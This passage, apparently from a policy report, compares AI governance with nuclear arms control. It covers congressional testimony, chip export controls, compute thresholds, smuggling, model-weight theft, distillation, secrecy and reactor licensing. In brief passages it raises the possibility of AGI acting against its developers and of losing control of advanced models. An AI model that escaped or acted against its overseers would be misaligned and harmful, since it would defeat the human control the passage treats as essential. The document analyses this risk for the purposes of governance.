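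The witnesses had served or advised both parties. In *Written Statement of Jon Finer*, Finer (2026) identifies himself as President Biden's principal deputy national security advisor. He told the committee that if Washington loosened its limits on American companies, allies would have a reason to loosen theirs. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative group American Compass, called denying advanced computing power to adversaries a matter of national security. He then said he had copied his message word for word from the Trump administration, whose chip sales the committee was criticizing.

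Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security advisor in Trump's first term, came closest to a nuclear comparison. His testimony appears in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), from the research group Foundation for Defense of Democracies. He asked lawmakers to imagine selling China the propulsion systems that make American nuclear submarines quiet, and said people would laugh at the idea that this was open to debate. He wanted Congress to reverse the H200 decision. His example is about keeping a military advantage, since China has had nuclear submarines for decades. The same reasoning would support denying China almost any advanced military technology.

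### Scale of harm and arms control

Sanders made the strongest claim about harm. When CBS News asked him on September 15, 2026, whether he equated AI with nuclear weapons, he said its potential danger was "probably greater than nuclear weapons", according to Gulf News' *Calls grow in Washington to treat AI risks like nuclear weapons controls*. He also thought the comparison was appropriate for criminal penalties, and defended the 20-year prison terms in his bill by saying the technology could threaten humanity.

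Governments have seen what nuclear weapons do to a city. Sanders is comparing them with what future AI might do if people lost control of it. His argument can still work without a past catastrophe, because lawmakers who waited for an irreversible disaster to prove the risk would act too late to prevent it. But he needs some evidence that a disaster worse than nuclear war is reasonably likely, and the 2026 incidents provide little.

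Even if AI is as dangerous as Sanders thinks, the nuclear comparison doesn't by itself justify a ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 keep them. Sanders would prohibit superintelligence for everyone, including the US government, which is stricter than what those states accepted for themselves. He could reply that a country can keep a bomb in storage, but nobody knows how to store a superintelligence safely. That is a good reason for a stricter rule, but it depends on a difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

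He also wants international agreements against superintelligence. Arms control makes sense only if each rival fears the outcome more than it wants the advantage, and can check that the other is complying. Beall came close to this argument at the June 2025 hearing, according to the transcript published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He said the United States should keep outcompeting China but find ways to channel the competition "away from mutual destruction". He saw room to discuss limits on superintelligence if the two countries could work out verification measures.

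In 2023 Altman cited the IAEA as evidence that countries had solved a similar problem before. He admitted that calling for a global body sounded naive, but thought American influence over AI companies and the chip supply chain made international standards workable. That influence gives Washington bargaining power, but China may not share the fear of AI behind the proposal. If it doesn't, it may see the standards as an attempt to keep it behind.

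### Why the Manhattan Project and nonproliferation can conflict

Lawmakers can draw opposite AGI policies from the history of nuclear weapons, depending on whether they take the Manhattan Project or the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their model. Supporters of each thought nuclear weapons gave their owners enormous power, but they disagreed about when that power was most dangerous.

In 1942 American leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so they put money and scientists into building it quickly. By 1968 the concern had shifted from who would own the bomb to how many countries would. Governments feared that each new owner would add to the risk of war, accident or theft, so they agreed on restraint and inspections.

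If Congress funded a Manhattan Project for AGI, officials would gather chips and researchers and would be reluctant to stop for tests, because any delay might help China. If the program succeeded, spies could steal the model's weights. China would also have a strong reason to speed up its own work as soon as it learned of the program. In proliferation terms, the program would create the first owner of AGI and make a second more likely.

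A lawmaker could try to combine the two by having the United States build AGI first and then stop everyone else from building it. The United States tried roughly this with the bomb, with discouraging results. Soviet spies got inside the project, and five countries had the bomb by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, 23 years after Hiroshima.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes what several scholars have concluded from the early nuclear period. The philosopher Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that even secrecy that strict would leave rival AI teams close behind, giving the leader very little time to work on safety. Boudreaux and colleagues note that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.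 China could easily raise the same objection if the United States raced to AGI and then proposed that everyone stop.

Races can also continue after the reason for them is gone. American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued.

The possibility of losing control of AGI makes the combined strategy even riskier. A nuclear bomb can be locked away and does nothing until someone uses it. If AGI could act against its developers, winning the race could itself cause the disaster. The Manhattan Project and the treaty offer little guidance on that danger because, in both cases, people assumed the owner would control the weapon.

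Both sides can still support chip controls against China, but they would have to disagree about whether Washington should fund AGI or let anyone train it.

### How far the parties agree

The table has four Republican lawmakers, three Democrats and one independent, so members of both parties make the comparison. The kind of comparison a speaker makes is a better guide than party to the policy they want. Graham, Welch and Khanna all used nuclear power as their example and wanted a federal agency. Sheehy and the US-China commission both talked about a race and wanted the country to build faster.

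Lawmakers agree less on other points, even when they share a concern. Coons and Moolenaar both worried about proliferation, but Coons wanted a shared scientific body and Moolenaar wanted to keep technology from China. Hawley and Sanders both considered catastrophic harm, but Hawley wanted to rely on the courts and Sanders favored prison sentences. Hawley has since moved toward regulation, introducing a bill with Blumenthal that would make testing compulsory.

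These statements are too few to be firm evidence about either party as a whole. The race comparison looks Republican in the table, for example, but Democrats such as Ritchie Torres also want to reach superintelligence first and argue for it without mentioning nuclear weapons. Graham's support for licensing dates from 2023, before Trump and the Republican leadership in the House came out against new rules. A member who compares AI with nuclear weapons may vote for a license, a subsidy or a ban, so sponsors looking for votes would need to ask which of these the member supports.

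### Those who reject the comparison

Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the comparison's best-known critic. Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang called this "lunacy" and said China already had the computing power it needed for major AI development, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. In a podcast interview that dev.ua reported, he said Nvidia was not enriching uranium and that China could eventually make such chips itself.

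Huang gave another reason in remarks quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for video games and AI. He said a billion people have one and he recommends them to his family, but "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody".

Amodei's comparison of chips with finished weapons goes too far, because chips have countless harmless uses and a buyer needs much more than chips to do serious damage. But most of the billion people who own chips have a graphics card in a home computer, and American export controls target the much more powerful chips in data centers. Governments similarly worry about large amounts of enriched uranium, although ordinary uranium is fairly common and harmless enough to handle with simple precautions.

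Huang is right that China will make its own chips in the long run, but delaying that can still be worthwhile. The Soviet Union was going to build a bomb eventually, and the United States still had good reason not to help. Pottinger's evidence suggests the delay could last years. He cited an estimate that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as those of the Chinese company Huawei and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He also quoted a leading AI scientist at the Chinese company Alibaba, who gave China at most a 20 percent chance of having the world's top AI company within five years. Pottinger was arguing for export controls, Chinese scientists who want more government money have a reason to sound gloomy, and Huang wants to sell chips.

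Other critics deny that the danger exists. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir, called belief in an AI catastrophe a "doomsday cult", and Trump called it a hoax. If they are right, Sanders's comparison fails, but Graham's could still hold, because many things that require a license could never destroy humanity.

Hatz collects further objections from scholars. Nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies lead the research, and experts disagree about the risks. Most scholars avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race because so much of it does not involve weapons.

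### Uses that don't depend on similarity

Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University in Sweden, thinks these objections miss much of what the comparison is for. She searched two large databases of academic work, a preprint archive and the web for English-language writing on AI and nuclear technology. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew lessons from nuclear history, theory or institutions, and she added others from their reference lists. She excluded works that made no recommendations or discussed the comparison without engaging properly with a nuclear case, which left 43.

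She sorted them into four subjects: the early history of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Her main finding is that the nuclear comparison serves several purposes that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike.

One purpose of the comparison is to borrow concepts. Nuclear strategists have spent decades working out what deterrence and stability mean, and researchers can use those terms to describe exactly how AI differs. Another purpose is to learn from failure. If a nuclear policy worked only because inspectors could measure physical material, a similar policy may not work for software. A third is to make bold proposals respectable. In the 1940s, officials seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work, so a similar proposal for AI is harder to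 dismiss.

The finding is useful, but the way she selected works made it more likely. She left out works that criticize the comparison without studying a nuclear case, and works that recommend nothing, so the remaining authors were likely to have found nuclear history helpful. She also gives examples of each purpose but doesn't count how many of the 43 works have it.

Her defense works better for some lawmakers than for others. Hawley used his question about the printing press and the bomb to say that Americans still had a choice, and it would have made that point even if AI and the bomb had little else in common. Graham cited reactors to argue for a license, and Moolenaar cited the Khan network to argue for rules on chips and model weights. Their arguments depend on whether AI is similar enough to nuclear technology for those controls to work.

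## Whether AI chips and models can be controlled like nuclear materials

A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to produce, so governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling these materials. If AI depends on a similarly scarce ingredient, governments could slow its spread in the same way, without judging what each model can do. The two candidates are the chips used for training and the weights that training produces.

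### How nuclear material control works

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which can't sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it fast in centrifuges. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, leaving the gas near the center richer in uranium-235. The change from one centrifuge is small, so a plant passes the gas through a long series of them. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons usually need about 90 percent.

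Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. To use it in a bomb, a country must also separate it chemically from highly radioactive spent fuel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 percent or more). These figures allow for losses during manufacture. Critics still consider them too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

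Inspectors check for missing material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 90. It should have 510 left. If it has only 501, 9 kilograms are missing, which is more than a significant quantity, and the operator has to explain the loss. For material that is nearly ready for use in a bomb, the agency aims to detect such a loss within about a month.

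Nuclear accounting has limits too. At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals.

### How many chips a frontier model needs

Both compute-based bills in Congress set their threshold at 10^26 operations. Assume again that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, which is about right for Nvidia's H200, and that the developer gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. Each chip then performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a developer needs about 32,000 chips to reach the threshold in that time.

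On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast released export licensing records that are normally confidential. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,868. The approved chips would be enough for 27 of these training runs at once. The records show what Commerce was willing to allow, but none of the chips had shipped by May 11.

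The table applies the same assumptions to the approvals for four companies, using figures from Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 19 days |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 39 days |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 67 days |
| BYD | 4,000 | About two years |

In practice these companies would need many of the chips to serve customers, so their training runs would take longer. But the last row shows why 32,000 chips is not a significant quantity in the nuclear sense. BYD, a carmaker, could reach the threshold with an eighth of that number by training for longer, whereas someone with 1 kilogram of plutonium can't make a bomb however long they wait.

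### Where chips resemble nuclear material

AI chips come from fewer suppliers than uranium, which more than a dozen countries mine. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. The United States and a few friendly governments can therefore restrict most of the world's supply.

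Large training runs are also hard to hide because they use so much power. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 32,000 chips need about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 average American homes. An enrichment plant can be far less conspicuous. Iran built one inside a mountain near the city of Qom, and Western governments did not reveal it until 2009. But many ordinary data centers also use 45 megawatts, and a satellite can't show what a data center is computing.

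Chips should even be easier to count than plutonium, because they are separate objects with serial numbers, while some plutonium gets stuck in pipes and has to be estimated. A trusted server can also help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away, which rules out China. The check works only if the chip is online and identifies itself in a way that smugglers can't fake.

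No one yet keeps a complete record of where AI chips go. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that smuggled chips reached China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said this happened because the supply chain was too complicated to track. Inspectors would not accept that explanation from a nuclear operator for missing plutonium. Chips are easier to track in principle, so much of this difference comes from what governments have required of each industry.

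### Where the comparison with chips fails

Nuclear technology and AI chips both have civilian and military uses, but uranium's enrichment level helps separate the two. Reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent can't explode like a bomb, and inspectors can measure the level from a small sample. Chips have no equivalent measure, because the same H200 can be used to recommend videos or to help train a cyberweapon.

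A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 shows the difficulty of controlling chips according to their use. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or content, as long as someone files an online report. The exemption is reasonable for an online shop, but Commerce needs some way to learn whether the chips are doing anything else.

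Physics limits how far engineers can reduce the plutonium in a bomb, but the compute needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, two years from now 4,000 chips could do the training that takes 32,000 today. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

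American developers benefit from the same improvements, so a country with fewer chips may still stay behind. Chip controls are therefore better at preserving a lead over China than at preventing everyone else from gaining a particular ability, such as hacking a bank. This makes them less useful against terrorist groups, which don't need the best model.

A country must physically possess nuclear material to build a bomb, but a developer in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia and train a model on them remotely. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, said senators had seen reports of this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

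The November rule is meant to close this gap by requiring an export license for advanced chips going to any data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Holland & Knight gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, a chip performing 10^15 operations a second counts as 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 chips. A cluster that small would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule should therefore apply long before a Chinese company can rent enough chips for a frontier run, and splitting the work among linked data centers doesn't avoid it.

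If a foreign data center won't provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the exporter knows the chips need a license. This presumption is closer to nuclear practice because it puts the burden on the people handling the goods. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now generally need a license too.

The rule has already had some effect. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's B300 chips. But the rule works mainly by licensing shipments, so Commerce has less control over chips already installed abroad.

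### Why model weights are harder to control

AI chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they are reusable machines for making something dangerous. If a country acquires centrifuges despite controls, inspectors can still look for the enriched uranium they produce. Inspectors have no equivalent check for AI, because the trained model a data center produces is a computer file, with no nuclear material to detect.

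A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. An ordinary fast internet connection of one gigabit a second can transfer that in a little over two hours. Material accounting works by finding shortfalls, such as the 8 kilograms missing from a plant after someone steals that much plutonium. It can't detect a spy copying a model, because the developer still has every weight.

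Developers can slow copying by limiting outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, the same transfer takes more than nine days, which gives the company's security staff a better chance of noticing it. But American companies may not be ready for a determined government. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House hearing in April 2026 that the country could not protect its model weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026).

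The November rule that tightened controls on chips also formally repealed the Biden-era export control on model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them. A state that wanted to run a million AI agents, or to train a better model from the stolen one, would need many chips, so chip controls would limit what it could do. But a criminal group that needs only one copy could rent a single server.

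**Distillation** lets a developer copy some of a model's ability without stealing its weights. The developer sends another company's model a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This requires only the outputs that any customer can buy. The company being copied can close accounts with suspiciously heavy use, but the copier can spread the questions over thousands of accounts.

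Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a research group, told the April hearing that leading AI researchers he had spoken to consistently attributed China's rapid progress to distillation and to access to American computing power, including the chips Chinese companies use to train on distilled answers. His evidence is secondhand, and researchers at American companies have a reason to credit their own work for a competitor's success. If he is right, chip controls also make distillation harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agreed that distillation was a major issue but ranked access to compute alongside it.

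**Published weights** are beyond the reach of export controls once people have downloaded them. This matters less the further open models lag behind closed ones. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have published weights and the leading American ones do not, so this is also a rough estimate of how far open models lag. In October 2025 Epoch had compared open and closed models directly and found an average lag of about three months. Both estimates rely on benchmarks, which can exaggerate the ability of models trained to do well on them.

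On either estimate, keeping the best American weights secret delays the spread of an ability by months. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb, and most countries never have. A few months can still be useful if people use them to prepare. At the April hearing André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, pointed out that Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public because hackers could use it to find flaws in financial systems and critical infrastructure. Banks and power companies could use the delay to repair those flaws before hackers can find them with an open model. The delay would help less against biological weapons, because few people can prepare for one in a few months.

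### The dispute over chip sales to China in 2026

The dispute over selling AI chips to China is the best available test of whether Washington can control the chips in practice. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the company's H200 chip in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. According to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), the conditions included third-party review and limits tied to Nvidia's sales to American customers.

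Nvidia asked some of the intended buyers for their views on those conditions. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told members of Congress that Commerce had shared its proposals with Nvidia, which then consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly others. He passed their views on to US officials, according to a committee summary described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but the Pentagon lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company. It is unclear whether Commerce changed anything in response to the feedback.

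Some licensed chips seem to have reached China after May. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from licensed sales there. If the chips cost $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, enough for two or three of the 90-day runs. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. Reuters also reported that a Chinese university that had close ties to the military and was on a US export blacklist bought H200s in October.

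#### Smuggling

Chips also reach China without a license. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to crimes in which they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be a little over 5,000 chips. Others charged in the same investigation allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, a simple way to defeat a tracking system based on paperwork.

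The Megaspeed case may be much bigger. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it was diverting some to China. KIOS's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to inspect some of the chips in its data centers and that Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until November 23, 2026. The list restricts exports to foreign companies the government considers a security risk. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling.

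Whatever the investigators conclude, they have needed about two years to establish where the chips are. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of bomb-ready material within about a month. A large shipment of chips could be used to train a frontier model and start to become obsolete before an investigation that long ends.

The case drew much more attention after *The New York Times* reported in October that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair but said he did not believe she was a spy. China also denies it. At the December 3 hearing, he publicly admitted that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had long denied.

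#### The bills

Lawmakers from both parties want to add several chip bills to the annual defense bill. These chip bills address different weaknesses, and most have a rough nuclear counterpart. The table's descriptions draw on The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* and on Lau and colleagues.

| Bill | What it would do | Closest nuclear counterpart |
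|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries; the latest version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced ones to China and remote access to them | Congress's review of nuclear cooperation agreements |
| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers track the location of advanced chips and report suspected diversion | Material accounting |
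| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling and servicing chipmaking equipment for China | The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate limits on nuclear exports |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce regulate Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips abroad | None |

The AI OVERWATCH Act mostly changes who decides on chip exports. It would have given Congress a chance to stop the H200 approvals, but congressional review does nothing about chips that smugglers never declare. The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling more directly by creating the record that Huang said was too complicated to keep. Nvidia took a partial step in that direction at the end of November, when it said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its location-tracking technology.

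The MATCH Act could matter most in the long run because China can't become self-sufficient in advanced chips without the machines to make them. However, the bill depends on pressuring the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies would lose sales to China.

#### The defense bill

The last attempt to use the defense bill failed. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after the White House objected. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* notes that Huang had met Trump beforehand and that the administration approved the H200 sales weeks later.

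This year's bill has faced opposition for other reasons. The House passed its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version over Iran and the total budget (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). By then, lawmakers were trying to add three of the chip measures, and Beijing had denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

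Support for new chip limits has grown since the Nvidia scandal. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits very likely. On December 3, Tim Scott backed the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support matters because his Banking Committee oversees export controls in the Senate.

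In early December it is still unclear which of the chip measures, if any, the final defense bill will contain. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. Trump did, however, veto a defense bill in 2020. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gives at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing, but this is a guess, and he wants stricter rules. Both men spoke to Marketplace for *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). If the measures fail, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

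### The case against tighter controls

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip bills with a 1998 measure he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. The United States lost business, and its competitors had a new reason to do without its technology.

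He sees the same thing happening with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, while American companies lost market share. Keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market where it can improve its products. Nvidia also loses money it could spend on research, and foreign customers who worry about American restrictions may choose Chinese chips. Opponents add that smuggling shows people can evade existing controls, but doesn't show that stricter ones would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the proposed security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

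The argument about revenue is weak for now. China accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter before Nvidia reported the $2.4 billion, and the company could still finance its research. The future market Nvidia would give up could be large, but only if Beijing let Chinese companies keep buying American chips once Huawei's were good enough.

A more serious objection is that controls encourage Chinese self-reliance, and they do give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei. But Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad American controls on AI chips, and would be unlikely to abandon its pursuit of self-reliance because Nvidia was allowed to sell the H200. The number of chips Huawei ships also overstates its progress. If each has a fifth of the performance of the best American chip, as in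 the estimate Pottinger gave Congress, 572,000 Huawei chips equal about 114,000 of the best American ones. Commerce approved far more than 114,000 chips for Chinese buyers in less than six months, although most were H200s or similar chips, not the best available.

The satellite example is a better argument against slow licensing for buyers in third countries than against refusing to sell chips to China. European companies could already build good satellites, so American restrictions mainly moved sales to them. No company outside the American-led supply chain can yet match the best AI chips, so Chinese buyers who are refused them can't turn to an equally good supplier. But a data center in Malaysia may settle for Huawei's chips if a license for Nvidia's takes months, and the United States would then lose both the sale and any chance of tracking the chips. That is a reason to keep licensing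 quick for customers who let someone verify where their chips are.

Chip controls can also be useful even if some chips get through. Beall estimates that smugglers brought about 100,000 chips into China in 2024, enough for three of the 90-day runs. The licenses Commerce approved would have allowed nearly nine times as many. A control that lets through 100,000 chips can still slow a rival that wants a million, whereas a nuclear control that lets through enough plutonium for one bomb has failed.

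Stricter laws would still depend on the people enforcing them. Both parties say the Commerce Department's export control agency has too few experts, and the president, who would oversee it, opposed last year's bill and calls Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a genius. Requiring Nvidia to track its chips won't achieve much if nobody at Commerce follows up when one appears in a country where it isn't allowed.

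## Whether nuclear secrecy, licensing, treaties and deterrence fit AI

Chip controls can slow a foreign rival, but they do little about what scientists already know or what an American company does with chips it legally owns. Governments have handled similar problems in nuclear policy with secrecy laws, reactor licenses, treaties and deterrence.

### Secrecy

For most government secrets, an official has to decide that releasing the information would damage national security and then classify it, which is normally possible only if the government owns or controls it. Nuclear information needs no such decision. Lawyers call it "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it. The definition in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* covers all information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material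 (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and using that material to produce energy. On the government's reading, this includes an idea a private citizen works out at home.

The Atomic Energy Act is in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, "The Public Health and Welfare." Under the act, someone who acquires restricted data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life.

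In 1979 the government made its best-known attempt to enforce this secrecy against the press, suing to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written it from published material, factory tours and interviews, without access to secret documents. The government argued that the article was restricted data even if its parts were public.

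In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing. The Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Warren treated this case differently because Congress had passed a law allowing courts to block the release of restricted data, and because he feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to a nuclear war.

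The magazine appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from a computer programmer containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. Enforcing the secrecy rule had delayed the article by about six months and made it famous. The courts never settled whether the government can enforce the rule against someone who works from public sources.

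An AI version of the rule would make methods for building the most capable models secret as soon as a researcher discovered them. None of the bills in Congress described so far would do this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) supports a milder version, which would protect model weights and sensitive research much as governments protect information about weapons of mass destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which prepares training data.

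It is too late to keep the basic methods of AI secret. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most leading language models, in 2017. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek explained how it had used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason, and released the model's weights. New methods usually improve on published ones, so a secrecy rule would have to cover small additions to public knowledge.

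Suppose a graduate student in Ohio finds a way to train language models with 10 percent less compute. Under a "born secret" rule, she could not tell her supervisor unless both had security clearances. Hospitals and software companies would have to do without the improvement, and a student in Beijing might publish the same idea a month later. A court would also struggle to find that a 10 percent saving posed anything like the danger that persuaded Warren.

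Nuclear secrecy had a similar problem with reactors, which have civilian uses. Private companies could not build an industry on information they were not allowed to see, so the government declassified much of it in the 1950s. AI methods are more like reactor technology than like hydrogen bomb designs, which have only one use.

Secrecy would also limit whom a program could hire. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Chinese nationals make up a large share of the top researchers an American superintelligence project would want. Strict clearance rules would exclude many of them, and some would probably go to work for a Chinese laboratory.

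Secrecy suits model weights much better than it suits research ideas. A company creates the weights at a known time and place, and nobody can work them out by reading papers. Congress could require companies to guard the weights of their most capable models without limiting what scientists publish or relying on the "born secret" rule.

### Licensing

U.S. law prohibits anyone in the United States from making, owning or using a nuclear reactor, or a plant that produces nuclear material, without a license. To get one, a company has to show what would happen in an accident. For example, engineers assume that a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, then calculate how hot the metal tubes around the fuel would get. If the result is above the traditional limit of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, the company has to change the design.

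Engineers also estimate how likely an accident is. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the main emergency cooling system fails one time in 100, and the backup also fails one time in 100. Multiplying these gives a pipe break with no emergency cooling once every 10 million years. This is valid only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011 they weren't, because one tsunami cut off the cooling and flooded most of the backup generators. Even so, a regulator can use the method to see which assumptions to question.

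AI developers can't make an equivalent calculation, because they have no complete list of the ways a model can fail and no physical laws that predict how often it will. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that the failures of advanced AI "may be fundamentally unpredictable", and that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the dangers nobody has thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers can't repeatedly run the later stages of automated AI research to see what happens, because one bad result could be irreversible.

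They contrast this with the first atomic test, which some Manhattan Project scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. They report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and that calculations suggested the real risk was lower. The scientists could do those calculations because they understood the physics of the atmosphere well. A company that promised a three-in-a-million chance of losing control of its next model would have no comparable way to support the number.

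This weakens the comparison between AI and reactors, but it doesn't rule out licenses. The government licensed the first private power reactors in the late 1950s, and the first full study of accident probabilities came out only in 1975. Until then, regulators assumed that a serious accident would happen, so they required reactors to be some distance from cities and inside a strong building that would contain the radiation.

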